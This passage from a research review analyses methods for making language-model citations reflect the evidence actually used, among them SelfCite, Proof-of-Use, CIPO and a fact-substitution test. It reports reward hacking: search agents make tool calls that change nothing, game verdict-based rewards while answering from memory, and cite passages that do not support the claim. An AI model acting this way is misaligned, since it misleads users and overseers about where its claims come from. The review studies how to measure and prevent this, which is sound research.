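Chuang and colleagues started from LongCite-8B, which had learned to cite numbered sentences by imitating examples. They first used the reward to improve its citations without any training, a procedure known as best-of-N selection:

1. The model writes an answer with citations in the usual way.
2. For each statement, the software goes back to the point where the citation begins and has the model write ten alternatives.
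3. It discards any alternative that cites more than 384 tokens of text, unless it cites only a single sentence.
4. It computes the reward of each remaining alternative and inserts the best one into the answer.

The length limit is necessary because the reward does not penalize citing too much. A model that cited the entire document would get a reward of log p(s | C) minus the log probability of s with no document, which is high for any statement that depends on the document.

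One answer summarised a government report on data privacy. For a long statement about international rules, SelfCite correctly selected a citation to sentences 302, 303 and 306, which had a reward of 0.578. The original citation, with a reward of 0.547, left out 302, which the statement needs, and included 305, which it doesn't. Taken at face value, these rewards mean the statement was about 1.8 times as probable given the selected sentences as given the rest of the report, a ratio only 3% higher than the original citation's.

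SelfCite does not always select the best citation. For a statement about a missile defence system, the selected citation added an irrelevant sentence to the original citation and dropped one that the statement relied on. The ten alternatives also include only 4.8 distinct citations per statement on average, so a good one may not be among them.

Selection is slow because writing the alternatives took 149 seconds per question and scoring them took 34, while LongCite-8B needs 24 seconds for an ordinary answer. Chuang and colleagues therefore trained the model to write the better citations directly. They took 2,000 documents and questions from LongCite's training data, had the model answer, and applied the selection. They paired each original answer with its improved version and trained the model to prefer the improved one. They used SimPO, a preference training method that saves memory because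 it doesn't need a second copy of the model for reference. The trained model answers in 26 seconds.

#### Why the rejected answers received random citations

The selected citations tend to be slightly longer than the originals, so a model trained on the pairs can learn just to cite more. To prevent this, Chuang and colleagues made both versions of an answer cite the same number of sentences. They added random sentences from near the rejected version's existing citations if it cited fewer, and removed some of its citations if it cited more.

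This step, called length balancing, was essential. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require information from several documents, training without it reduced citation F1 from 64.1 to 60.5 and increased the average citation length from 84 tokens to 153. Training with it raised F1 to 71.5.

The model could learn to avoid the random additions by sensing which sentences are relevant, without any information about their influence on the answer. But when Chuang and colleagues separately trained the model to prefer unshifted citations over ones shifted at random by a few sentences, F1 fell to about 42. Learning to avoid random errors therefore does not seem to explain the improvement.

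### The LongBench-Cite results

These are the average citation F1 scores on LongBench-Cite, which measure support:

| System | Citation F1 | Citation length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| LongCite-8B | 73.8 | 84 |
| LongCite-8B with selection | 77.5 | 93 |
| LongCite-8B with SelfCite training | 77.9 | 106 |
| SelfCite training, then selection | 79.1 | 95 |
| LongCite-8B trained with an entailment reward | 75.0 | 106 |
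| ContextCite, 32 runs | 64.3 | 93 |
| ContextCite, 256 runs | 68.9 | 101 |
| Claude Citations (Anthropic's commercial tool) | 81.3 | 89 |

LongCite-8B scores 73.8 here, instead of the original 72.0, because Chuang and colleagues ran it again.

The most useful comparison is with the entailment reward, which scores citations with an entailment model, as RSAT does, but was tested with the same starting model and training procedure as SelfCite. It improved F1 by 1.2 points, while SelfCite's reward improved it by 4.1 points with citations of the same length. The entailment reward did slightly better than SelfCite's on LongBench-Chat and worse on the other four datasets.

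The reward is based on influence, yet it does better on a test of support, perhaps partly because sentences that influence a statement usually also support it. ContextCite's scores fit this explanation, since it measures only influence and its F1 rose from 64.3 to 68.9 when more runs made its estimates more precise. An 8-billion-parameter model may also be a better judge of support than the entailment model, especially when a statement paraphrases several sentences. In that case, the hold could produce much of the gain without any information about what the model used.

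#### Drop or hold?

Chuang and colleagues compared different ways of choosing among the same alternatives on HotpotQA. The lengths are averages over the whole benchmark.

| Rule for choosing the citation | Citation F1 | Citation length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| No selection | 64.1 | 84 |
| Most probable citation | 63.4 | 75 |
| Longest citation | 65.1 | 140 |
| Highest drop | 66.6 | 93 |
| Highest hold | 67.0 | 93 |
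| Highest total reward | 68.8 | 93 |
| Highest total reward, limit of 256 tokens | 66.4 | 85 |

The drop and the hold help about equally, and combining them works better than using either alone, so the two parts contain different information about support. These results don't show which part makes citations more causally grounded, because the hold could score higher on support even if the drop were much better at finding the passages the model used.

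The last row helps separate the effect of better citations from that of longer ones. With a limit of 256 tokens, citations were about as long as the originals, and F1 was still 2.3 points higher, roughly half of the full gain of 4.7 points. Longer citations may account for some of the rest, but choosing the longest citation gained only one point.

On HotpotQA, F1 peaked at 71.5 with 2,000 training pairs and fell to 65.9 with 8,000, while citations grew to 158 tokens. Chuang and colleagues suspect that the model drifted away from the collected answers and picked up biases in the pairs. Generating new pairs from the trained model worked better, and F1 kept improving over three rounds of 2,000 pairs each, with most of the gain in the first.

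### What became more causal

Selection changes only the citation, so it cannot make a statement more dependent on the document, including one the model produced from memory. It can improve the choice of citation, since it picks the one with the strongest measured effect among the alternatives.

Training could in principle change the statements too, but the preference pairs provide little reason for it. Write c⁺ for the selected citation and c⁻ for the original one. For an answer with one statement, preference training increases this difference, where every probability is conditional on the question and the passages:

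log P(s, c⁺) − log P(s, c⁻) = log P(c⁺ | s) − log P(c⁻ | s)

Both versions contain the same statement, so its probability mostly cancels, leaving the choice of citation as the main difference. The cancellation is imperfect because SimPO averages over tokens and the two citations may differ in length. In longer answers, each statement also follows different citations in the two versions. But the pairs don't favour statements taken from the document over statements taken from memory, so SelfCite mainly trains a model to cite what influenced its statements.

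Chuang and colleagues also had GPT-4o rate the correctness of the answers without their citations. The score was 69.6 before training and 69.8 after. The largest changes on individual datasets were a fall of 1.8 points on HotpotQA and a rise of 2.0 on DuReader, a set of Chinese questions. These results are consistent with training having left the statements mostly unchanged, but they don't prove it, because a model could start taking its facts from the document instead of from memory and be correct just as often.

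The trained model also scored 71.5 on HotpotQA, higher than the 68.8 for the selected citations it had learned from. It may produce citations that rarely appeared among the ten alternatives, or now write statements that are easier to support. A researcher could distinguish these explanations by giving both models the original statements and asking them to add only the citations.

#### The missing influence measurement

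Chuang and colleagues describe their method as "effectively teaching the model to perform contributive context attribution itself". The main experiments don't establish this, because they measure support and correctness. They don't report whether removing the trained model's citations lowers the probability of a statement more than removing LongCite-8B's citations does. Measuring this would take little extra work, since the reward already uses the same calculation. An improvement is almost guaranteed for selection, which maximises the reward directly. It is also likely for the trained model, given its higher F1, but that remains an open question.

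Chuang and colleagues acknowledge that their method rewards citations for influencing the answer, while the benchmark measures whether citations support it. They argue that the two goals overlap in practice but accept that this is not guaranteed.

The benchmark can even penalise a model for citing only the text it used. *Reading Citations from Attention* explains that a statement without a citation gets a recall of 0 unless GPT-4o considers it a functional sentence, such as an introduction or a transition. A model would therefore lose points for leaving a remembered fact uncited and gain them for citing a sentence that agrees with it. The same paper reports F1 scores of 82.7 to 86.4 without any citation training. Its method reads citations from a single attention head, a component that determines which earlier tokens the model draws on. The researchers chose the head because it tends to point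 to sentences similar in meaning to the statement. A method can beat SelfCite on this benchmark, then, without testing what happens when the cited text is removed.

Zhou and colleagues did measure influence after using CREDIT to train models to name what they relied on. The hardest cases were answers that agreed with a user's suggestion, because agreement alone doesn't show whether the suggestion influenced the answer. On these, Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose from chance level (0.49) to 0.77, so models can learn to report influence rather than just agreement.

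The task was harder when the input contained two conflicting pieces of information, a setup closer to choosing among passages. Accuracy rose from 0.64 to 0.75, but when another AI's answer was the piece that mattered, the trained Qwen models named it only 8–9% of the time. A support score would not have revealed this failure. CREDIT also trains on examples where the correct report is "none", which SelfCite's ranking of citations doesn't provide.

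### Training without LongCite's labels

The main version of SelfCite still depends on GLM-4's labels, because it starts from LongCite-8B. Chuang and colleagues also tried replacing those labels with measurements of influence. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered questions about LongCite's documents, and ContextCite used 256 runs to score how much the documents' sentences influenced each statement. They turned sentences that scored at least 1.5 into citations, merging neighbours and keeping at most four groups per statement. This produced about 11,000 examples for supervised fine-tuning.

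| Stage | Citation F1 |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on ContextCite's citations | 65.7 |
| The same, with selection | 67.3 |
| Fine-tuning, then SelfCite training | 69.9 |
| Fine-tuning, SelfCite training and selection | 71.5 |

The model trained in both stages scored 69.9 in a single pass, slightly above the 68.9 that ContextCite reached with 256 runs per answer. A model can therefore learn to produce citations of similar quality, at least as measured by support, with a small fraction of the computation. The final score of 71.5 is still below LongCite-8B's starting score of 73.8.

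Citing also made answers less correct here. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 68.9 for correctness when it answered without citations and 63.3 when prompted to cite. After both training stages, it scored 64.7, so training recovered only a quarter of the loss.

The first stage of this version could teach a model to leave remembered facts uncited, an advantage for causal grounding that the F1 scores don't capture. Because of the threshold of 1.5, the training examples leave a statement uncited if no sentence strongly influenced it. But the software discarded every answer in which more than 30% of the statements lacked citations, which removed the answers that relied most on memory. The second stage may then undo some of what the first taught, since its reward is higher for citing a sentence that helps even slightly than for citing nothing.

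## Proof-of-Use: rewarding search agents for reacting to changed evidence

SelfCite tests what influenced an answer about one fixed document. A search agent gathers its own evidence over several steps, and at each step it can use the latest results or ignore them. *Proof-of-Use* (Ma, Huang et al., 2025) rewards agents for reacting when that evidence changes.

### Searches that change nothing

Agents such as Search-R1 earn reward for correct answers, and often for well-formed tool calls, even if no search result affects their reasoning. Ma and colleagues call this tool-call hacking.

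Proof-of-Use describes two symptoms: meaningful changes to the search results leave the agent's reasoning and answer unchanged, and the agent settles on very few tools. It measures the second. After training on a larger set of tools, DeepResearcher, an agent with format and answer rewards, made 94.6% of its calls to web search and only 3.2% to the browser that opens pages. That is weak evidence that the agent ignores its results, because an agent that took every fact from search snippets would show the same pattern.

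### A verdict before the reasoning

Proof-of-Use gives the agent four tools: web search, a browser, a local document search and a knowledge graph. The software attaches a unique identifier to every item they return. After each tool call, the agent must begin its next block of reasoning by stating whether the results were helpful, "yes" or "no". After a "yes" it lists the identifiers of the helpful items, and after a "no" it writes "null". It then reasons, searches again or answers.

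Suppose a search for the Corvale Bridge returns item 7 from a local history, item 8 about trams and item 9 about the town's market. The agent writes "yes", cites item 7, reasons that the bridge opened in 1931 and gives that date as its answer.

The agent gives its verdict before it reasons, so after a "no" it can call another tool instead of answering right away. However, as in other systems that select evidence first, the agent can still answer from memory.

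The agent, based on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, first learns the format by supervised fine-tuning on example runs from GPT-5. It then trains with GRPO, the algorithm RSAT also uses.

### The rewards for one step

The **citation check** gives a step +1 if it meets three conditions and −1 otherwise. The tags must be valid, the verdict must match the citations (a "yes" needs at least one identifier and a "no" needs none), and every identifier must belong to an item the tool returned. The software averages these scores over all steps after the first. An agent that answers without searching gets 0.

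The **evidence-sensitive reward** tests one randomly chosen step that passed the citation check. The software changes the evidence and recomputes the probability of the verdict "yes". The original probability is q and the new one is q′.

- If the agent said "yes", the software replaces the text of the cited items with passages on unrelated topics. The reward is q − q′.
- If the agent said "no", the software replaces one returned item with a passage that a language model wrote to look relevant, whether or not it is true. The reward is q′ − q.

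The **answer reward** combines two scores between 0 and 1. A judge model estimates how far the cited evidence supports the final answer, much as an entailment reward does, and a language model also compares the answer with the reference answer:

answer reward = α × support + (1 − α) × correctness

α = 1 / (1 + exp(−κ(τ − c)))

Here, c is a running average of the agent's correctness, τ is a threshold, and κ sets how quickly the weight shifts as c passes τ. With invented values of τ = 0.5 and κ = 8, α is 0.83 when average correctness is 0.3 and 0.17 when it is 0.7. Ma and colleagues give support more weight at first because correct answers are too rare early in training to learn from.

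The shift also weakens the incentive to ground the answer. If the agent answers 1931 but cites only the tram item, support is 0 and correctness is 1, so the answer reward rises from 0.17 early in training to 0.83 later.

The total is the average of the three rewards, or −1 if the output breaks the basic format. The table shows the scores of three agents on the bridge question, using invented probabilities. All three give the correct date and cite item 7.

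| | Takes the date from item 7 | Remembers the date but judges item 7 carefully | Remembers the date and always says "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" with the real item 7 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| "Yes" with off-topic text in item 7 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.93 |
| Citation check | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Evidence-sensitive reward | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.02 |
| Answer reward | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Total | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.67 |

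With format and answer rewards alone, all three agents would earn the same. Proof-of-Use improves on this by giving less to the agent with the automatic "yes". But the agent that remembers the date and judges item 7 carefully still earns exactly as much as the agent that uses the item.

### A sensitive verdict and a remembered answer

The evidence-sensitive reward depends on the probability of the verdict, which nothing the agent writes afterwards can change. To earn the reward, an agent only has to recognise whether a passage is relevant to its query, which it can do by comparing the two texts, regardless of where its answer comes from.

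Subtler edits to the evidence would not solve this. Suppose the software changed 1931 to 1947 in item 7. The item would still look helpful, so the verdict should stay "yes" and the reward would be about zero. A causally grounded answer would change to 1947, but the verdict can't show whether it did.

The agent also never writes a verdict on the changed evidence during training, so it gets no direct practice in rejecting it. A run may score well simply because its query found an obviously relevant page, so some of the reward may train the agent to search better instead of paying closer attention to the results.

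The lure that follows a "no" rewards the agent for becoming more confident when plausible but perhaps false text appears, which may make it easier to mislead. Planting false claims in the search results, as *EchoSpec* did with Search-R1, would test this.

The method could still improve causal grounding. The same weights produce the verdict and the reasoning, so an agent that learns to attend to evidence for one may do so for the other. The support score also pushes answers toward the cited text. Experiments would need to test whether causal grounding improves.

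### What the experiments measured

Ma and colleagues compared answers on seven question sets. These are simple averages of their results:

| Agent | Correct according to a judge model | Word overlap with the reference (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Proof-of-Use | 67.4 | 57.2 |
| DeepResearcher | 61.8 | 53.9 |
| DeepResearcher with the larger tool set | 60.2 | 52.6 |
| Proof-of-Use after fine-tuning only | 41.9 | 35.5 |

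The agent clearly gives better answers, although its lead is smaller when answers are scored by word overlap. On that measure, another agent beat it on three of the seven question sets. Adding a useless tool also lowered its score less. On BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, its score fell from 45.6 to 43.9, while DeepResearcher's fell from 38.9 to 31.8.

The comparison can't isolate the effect of the new rewards, because Proof-of-Use also had the GPT-5 examples and the verdict format. The most useful control would be the same fine-tuned model, trained further only on format and answers.

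In the ablations, removing the support score made training unstable and prone to collapse. Using a fixed mix of support and correctness slowed progress and worsened the final result, while testing two steps per run instead of one improved stability and final performance. Ma and colleagues say this confirms that the model learns to rely on supporting evidence. But the curves only show performance, which could also rise because the agent had learned to recognise poor results and search again.

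Proof-of-Use comes closest to a causal test in an example that replaces the text of a tool's response with the single word "content". DeepResearcher wrote that it had found the information and moved on, while the Proof-of-Use agent marked the response as unhelpful and tried another tool. The paper says this contrast holds across queries and steps, but it gives no rate and doesn't report whether final answers changed. A response with no information is also much easier to notice than a false one.

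#### The verdict line alone may explain the example

In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) got a similar improvement without training. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash call a tool that returned unusable data, such as a redacted or corrupted value. In 14.10% of cases, the model either presented a value that the data didn't support or gave a false reason for declining. The rate fell to 0.87% when they added one sentence to the prompt requiring the model to state, before answering, whether retrieval was OK or had failed.

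The Proof-of-Use agent must always fill in a line with its verdict, while DeepResearcher has no such line, so the format may account for much of the difference in the example. Running the same test on the agent after fine-tuning, but before training with the rewards, would show what the rewards add.

#### Testing what the agent does

*Proof-of-Use* needs a test of outcomes like the one in *From Evidence to Action* (2026), which withheld a decisive record from three agents that had to decide whether to carry out an action. Withholding the record lowered the probability of acting by 37 to 45 percentage points, but the agents still acted in about half of the cases. In 65 of the 66 episodes where they acted, the agent called the tool that should have held the record, though possibly after acting. An agent can evidently consult a source without basing its decision on what it finds.

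For Proof-of-Use, a researcher could apply value substitution to questions that the agent answers correctly without searching, and record both its verdict on the evidence and its final answer. The researcher would have to change the value in every tool's results, because an agent that rejects one source may find the original fact in another. A "yes" verdict followed by the original answer would reveal the weakness directly, since the agent would have called the false evidence helpful and then answered from memory.

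### Rewarding the text that follows a search

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Information Policy Optimization for Search Agents*, apply the reward to the reasoning itself. Their method, CIPO, takes the reasoning and the next query that the agent wrote after a search, then recomputes their probability while blocking the model's attention to the latest results. For a text of m tokens, the reward is:

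(1/m) × [log P(text | results visible) − log P(text | results masked)]

If a 20-token text has a log probability of −12 with the results visible and −30 with them masked, the reward is 18/20, or 0.9. A careful verdict followed by reasoning from memory would receive little reward.

An agent can still earn this reward by reacting to the wrong evidence, as the results for a 7-billion-parameter model show:

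| Reward | Use of supporting evidence | Use of irrelevant evidence | Answer F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer only | 21.9% | 11.3% | 37.2 |
| Masking reward only | 48.5% | 28.9% | 43.0 |
| Both | 60.7% | 9.1% | 50.4 |

The masking reward made the agent more responsive to everything it retrieved, and the answer reward made it selective. A language-model-assisted evaluation classified the agent's reasoning as driven by evidence in 41.9% of test runs, compared with 29.9% for IGPO, a method that rewards progress toward the correct answer.

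CIPO's masking reward excludes the final answer. CIPO also hides all the latest results at once, so it can't identify which item mattered. Proof-of-Use has the item identifiers that CIPO lacks. A natural way to combine the two would be to mask only the items the agent cites and measure how much less probable its next reasoning, or its answer, becomes. This would use SelfCite's probability drop to train a search agent.

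### Chains of cited facts

An agent can also reach a correct answer by a shortcut. Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining the Evidence*, describe a question that asks who took over a scenic road in the early 1970s. The agent is meant to identify the road by working through a chain of clues about a charity, a hospital, a city and a bus depot. An agent trained only on correct answers named the right organisation, the St. Lawrence Parks Commission, by recognising the road from the last few clues. It never identified the city, suggesting only that it might be Ottawa.

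Their reward, CaRR, uses a language model to split each question into single-step facts, with placeholders for the unknown names. A fact counts if the agent's final response names everything in it, the cited pages support it, and other supported facts connect it to the answer. The reward is the share of facts that count, and only correct answers receive it.

Suppose a question has ten facts. One correct run connects three of them, and the best run in its group connects nine. CaRR divides each share by the best in the group and gives the result a weight of 0.3:

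- Shortcut: 0.7 + 0.3 × (3/9) = 0.80
- Best run: 0.7 + 0.3 × (9/9) = 1.00

CaRR improved both the answers and their documented support compared with answer rewards alone. On questions that all versions of a 30-billion-parameter agent could solve, the average number of connected facts was 4.5 out of 10.1 before reinforcement learning, 4.0 after training with answer rewards alone, and 5.2 after training with CaRR. With a long context, accuracy on BrowseComp, a set of hard search questions, was 18.9% with answer rewards alone and 24.8% with CaRR.

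However, it rewards support and includes no test that removes or changes evidence. An agent can still guess the answer from the last clues and then collect pages for the other clues. Such checking is useful, and it can make the answer depend on the evidence if the agent would drop a guess that a page contradicts.

One of the paper's successful examples gives some reason for doubt. A clue described a spy who blew his cover to a group of foreign officers. The CaRR-trained agent found an article that mentioned a former acquaintance instead, wrote "but we can cite that", and treated the clue as supported. The agent was looking for confirmation in this step, although its final answer was correct.

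### Reasoning that agrees with the results

Zhou and colleagues scored how well the reasoning of Search-R1 and DeSA fitted the agents' search results. They also turned scores of this kind into a reward called VERITAS. An agent gets 1 for a correct answer, up to 0.05 for reasoning that follows from the results it has just received, and up to 0.02 for an answer that appears in the reasoning before it. They also defined a score for whether each query follows from the reasoning, but gave it no weight because the agents already did well on it.

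With only the first of the two extra terms, the average score for reasoning that follows from the results rose from 0.61 to 0.70, and the share of correct answers rose from 43.1% to 44.7%. As in RSAT, the model that supplied the reward also measured the improvement. Like other rewards that compare texts, this one can't detect a remembered answer.

Another comparison in the paper shows that a format reward can make the written reasoning worse. A version of Search-R1 with an added format reward answered about as well as the original, but its score for reasoning that follows from the results was only 0.36. It often went straight from one set of results to the next query without discussing what it had found. The results may still have shaped the query, but a reader can't tell from the reasoning.

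### A citation check that rarely fired

The citation check in Proof-of-Use includes a rule against citing items that no tool returned. Liu, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested a similar rule in *HERALD* by comparing two training runs. The runs were identical except that in one, the agent lost an extra 1.2 points of reward whenever it cited a real document that its searches had not returned.

On 256 questions from each of three datasets, the agent with the extra penalty scored 2.02 points higher on citation precision and 1.46 points higher on support recall. But it made the citations that the penalty targets in 7 of 3,840 test runs, while the agent without the penalty made none.

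The check fired in only 18 of 58,368 rollouts. Those 18 fell into seven GRPO groups, and in two of those groups the averaging cancelled the penalty completely. The remaining five groups, out of about 7,300, seem too few to explain the gains. Each condition had only one training run, so ordinary variation between runs is at least as plausible an explanation.

Proof-of-Use may have the same limit. Its fine-tuning examples all pass the citation check, and GRPO learns only from reward differences between runs in a group. When every run in a group passes, the check has no effect on training.

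## Replacing facts in the passages: how many cited claims come from memory

None of the experiments on LongCite, RSAT, SelfCite or Proof-of-Use tested whether changing the facts in a model's passages changes its statements. Abbas and colleagues ran this test on six models by substituting values in the passages. They prompted the models to cite but did not train them, so their rates are a baseline for citation training and don't measure its effect.

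### One question, asked twice

The test works on numbers, such as years. Abbas and colleagues gave each model 800 questions from ASQA, with five retrieved passages per question. One question asked who plays Snowman in *Smokey and the Bandit*, and Qwen2.5-7B went through these steps:

1. The model answers with citations. Its answer mentions the film's year, 1977, which is also in the passages.
2. Software changes 1977 to 1952 throughout the passages, including their titles.
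3. The model answers again. It writes that Jerry Reed played the character in the 1977 film, and cites passages 2, 4 and 5.
4. The new answer contains 1977 and not 1952, so the software labels the claim as coming from memory.

The label applies only to the year. The passages may still have supplied Jerry Reed's name, which is the answer to the question, and the three citations may be good evidence for it.

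The same model did follow the edited passages when they dated the first iPhone to 1967, writing that it came out on June 29, 1967. The test measures only whether an answer depends on the passages, and this one did, even though it is wrong.

About 70% of the ASQA answers contained a suitable number, but only 17% of the ELI5 explanations and 22% of the QAMPARI lists did. The results therefore provide little evidence about claims without numbers.

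### Rates in six models

| Model | Claims from memory | Rate (95% interval) | Memory claims with a citation | Passage claims with a citation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 6 of 498 | 1.2% (0.6–2.6) | 17% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 27 of 417 | 6.5% (4.5–9.3) | 44% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 38 of 456 | 8.3% (6.1–11.2) | 95% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35 of 426 | 8.2% (6.0–11.2) | 100% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 56 of 420 | 13.3% (10.4–16.9) | 89% | 93% |
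| Llama-3.1-8B | 70 of 446 | 15.7% (12.6–19.4) | 94% | 98% |

Within the Qwen family, the rate rises with size, although the 3B and 7B models are level and most of the evidence for this trend comes from the smallest and largest models. Size is not the only factor, since Llama-3.1-8B has a higher rate than a Qwen model almost twice its size.

A larger model has probably memorized more facts, which would raise the rate even if it were no more likely than a small model to use a memorized fact over the passage. Comparing the models only on facts they have memorized would separate the two explanations, but Abbas and colleagues report that breakdown only for Qwen2.5-7B.

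The four models above 1.5 billion parameters attached citations to 89% to 100% of their claims from memory, about the same share as for claims from the passages. Readers could therefore infer almost nothing about where a number came from by checking whether it had a citation. These models could cite well. When they cited a claim from the passages, the citation pointed to a passage containing the number 86% to 99.5% of the time.

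#### How far the number moves

The rates in the table come from the default setting, which moves a year by 18 to 40 years. Abbas and colleagues tried two other distances on two of the models:

| Change to the year | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 5 years | 4.6% | 8.5% |
| 18 to 40 years | 8.2% | 13.3% |
| 120 to 200 years | 16.3% | 17.6% |

A model that refuses to date a modern film to the nineteenth century is showing good judgement, so the rate partly measures how implausible the edit was. Abbas and colleagues accept that the rate is better described as "resistance to contradicting evidence" than as a measure of where a claim came from. They consider the rate under the smallest change the closest approximation to a claim's origin, and the other four models would probably also have lower rates under that change.

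Even a small change creates a conflict with the model's memory that was absent from the original run, so some claims labelled as memory may have originally come from the passages. Wallat and colleagues proposed a check of this kind but did not run it, and they also expected that a model might respond by relying on its memory. The opposite error is also possible, because a model may recall a fact weakly and abandon it once the passages disagree.

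### Overlooked titles and unclear answers

The first version of the test produced rates about twice as high because it replaced the number in each passage's text but not in its title. A passage could still be titled "2016 Summer Olympics" after the year in its text had been changed to 2029, and a model that read 2016 in the title appeared to have remembered it.

A blind human check revealed the mistake. Human judgements differed from the automatic labels in 18 of 97 cases, and the mistake caused 15 of these differences. Depending on the condition, between 31% and 95% of the claims labelled as coming from memory still had the true number visible in a title or the question. Abbas and colleagues then edited the titles too and dropped cases where the number appeared in the question.

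| Model | Questions | First version | Corrected version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | ASQA | 22.3% | 15.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | ASQA | 18.7% | 8.2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | ASQA | 12.4% | 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | ELI5 | 14.7% | 4.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | QAMPARI | 16.2% | 2.4% |

The last two corrected rates are based on only four and three memory claims. Before the correction, all five rates were between 12% and 22%, and Abbas and colleagues at first took this to mean that the rate was stable across datasets.

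Subtler clues may remain in the passages. If a passage says that a singer was born in 1950 and released an album at 27, a model can work out the release year, 1977, after the software has deleted it. The test would then count the claim as memory even though the model used the passages.

Replacing numbers as strings of characters causes smaller errors. The software treats a number as a year only if it lies between 1600 and 2029, and scales other numbers up or down. In one case, it moved the founding of the Seljuk Empire from 1037 to 1866. Leaving out the affected claims lowers the rate for Qwen2.5-7B only from 8.2% to 8.0%.

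#### Answers without a label

Between 19% and 24% of cases had no label because the new answer contained neither the original number nor the false one. If a fifth of cases are unlabeled and the rate among the rest is 8.2%, the overall rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 27%. The upper figure assumes that every unlabeled case came from memory, which is unlikely, since many of these answers may have left the number out.

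#### The model that objected

Qwen2.5-14B often flagged a problem with the passages. Asked when the last season of *Jersey Shore* aired, it gave the passages' false year, 2029, with two citations, then added that the dates seemed unusually high and might be an error. In 140 cases, a quarter of its total, it gave both the false number and the one from memory, and disputed the source. Llama-3.1-8B did this five times, Qwen2.5-7B once and the smaller models never.

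Abbas and colleagues count these cases as following the passages, because the answer reports the false number. Leaving them out would raise Qwen2.5-14B's rate from 13.3% to 20.0%. In a second blind check, of 120 of this model's answers, the majority of three annotators agreed with 83% of the labels. In 15 of the 20 disagreements, the model had followed the passage while objecting to it, and the annotators labeled the answer as coming from memory.

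Such an answer is better for a reader than either of the outcomes the test was designed for, because it reports what the source says and warns that the source may be wrong. But if larger models recognise edited passages more often, the test may be less representative of their ordinary behaviour. Even among edits that changed the year by five years or less, Qwen2.5-14B objected in 43 cases.

The substitution test could show how larger models behave, including closed ones. It compares two answers, so it would work on any model that accepts passages from the user. Abbas and colleagues say that their method needs token probabilities, which developers of closed models do not provide, but only their detection methods need them.

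### More demonstrations, more claims from memory

The share of Qwen2.5-7B's claims that came from memory rose with the number of demonstrations in the prompt, from 5.4% with none to 8.2% with two and 12.6% with four (p = 0.0003). Changing the number of passages between one, three, five and ten made no clear difference.

Abbas and colleagues say that demonstrations teach the citation format, but the demonstrations contained much more than a format. If learning the format itself made a model rely more on memory, citation training would have a serious problem.

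The appendix that reports the effect does not reproduce the demonstrations, but the prompts are the defaults from ALCE, the benchmark by Gao and colleagues. Each ALCE demonstration is a complete worked example, with numbered and titled passages, a question and a cited answer. By default, ALCE draws two from a pool of four. Adding demonstrations makes the prompt much longer, puts unrelated passages before the relevant ones, and shows the model how long and detailed its answers should be. Any of these changes could affect how often a model relies on memory.

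Abbas and colleagues suggest that a model which cites more readily has more citable claims to get wrong. This explanation doesn't work either, because the rate is a share of all labelled claims, including those without citations, so extra claims would increase both the numerator and the denominator.

A simple control would use the same demonstrations with the citation markers deleted. If the rate still rose to about 12.6%, the format would not be the cause. For now, the result shows that rates from different prompts are not comparable.

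### Why entailment checks scored at chance

Running every question twice takes a lot of compute, so Abbas and colleagues also looked for a way to detect memory claims without a second answer. They compared ten methods by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a randomly chosen memory claim is scored as more suspicious than a randomly chosen passage claim, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.

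Suppose two memory claims get scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three passage claims get 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. The memory claim has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83.

An entailment model that treated low support as suspicious averaged 0.51 across the six language models. Three other entailment models did not do meaningfully better. Abbas and colleagues argue that the problem is structural, because a model that answers from memory picks a citation that agrees with its answer. The support is then real, so a support check can't detect that the answer came from memory. This argument is sound in ordinary use.

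However, the entailment model performed close to chance in the most direct version of the experiment, where it read only the edited passages that each Qwen2.5-7B claim cited. None of the 35 memory claims had its number in the cited passage, while 96.5% of the cited passage claims did. Searching the cited passage for the number would therefore give an AUROC of about 0.98. The entailment model scored 0.53 and gave the memory claims slightly more support on average.

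The entailment model failed in this experiment because it missed a changed number, so it would presumably also miss many ordinary citations with the wrong date. The number search would be useless outside the experiment, because real passages usually contain the facts that the language model remembers.

### What the other detectors measure

| Score for each claim | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Change in the model's uncertainty at the disputed number when all passages are removed | 0.79 |
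| Change in the whole probability distribution at that number | 0.79 |
| ConSens: how predictable the text is with and without the passages | 0.70 |
| Probability of the sentence with and without the passages | 0.67 |
| Sufficiency: SelfCite's "hold" | 0.67 |
| Leave-one-out, sum over passages | 0.62 |
| Leave-one-out, highest-scoring passage | 0.61 |
| Necessity: SelfCite's "drop" | 0.59 |
| Entailment | 0.51 |
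| TrustMargin: a probability margin for choosing between memory and passages | 0.46 |

The two best methods use only the disputed number. Most of the dozen or so tokens in a sentence carry no information about where that number came from, so averaging over the whole sentence weakens the evidence.

In real use, nobody would tell the detector which number to check. When it checked every number in an answer by Qwen2.5-7B and took the most suspicious, its AUROC fell from 0.76 to 0.67. It ranked the disputed number first in about half of the answers, compared with a quarter by chance.

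#### Knowing a fact and using memory

The best detectors compare the model's predictions with and without the passages. If the model already assigns 1977 a high probability without them, the year looks suspicious. But this only shows that the model could have produced the year from memory, not that it did.

For 220 claims, Qwen2.5-7B could produce the number without any passages. After the passages were edited, it kept the original number for 29 of these claims (13.2%) and followed the passages for the other 191. Of the 205 claims where it could not produce the number, 6 counted as answers from memory (2.9%). Knowing a fact therefore makes an answer from memory much more likely, but a detector that flagged every known fact as an answer from memory would be wrong 191 times out of 220.

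Among the known facts, the AUROC of the best signal fell from 0.78 to 0.65. Scores computed only with the passages present did not help in five of the six models, because the model is then confident in the number whether it came from the passages or from memory.

#### Flagging claims for readers

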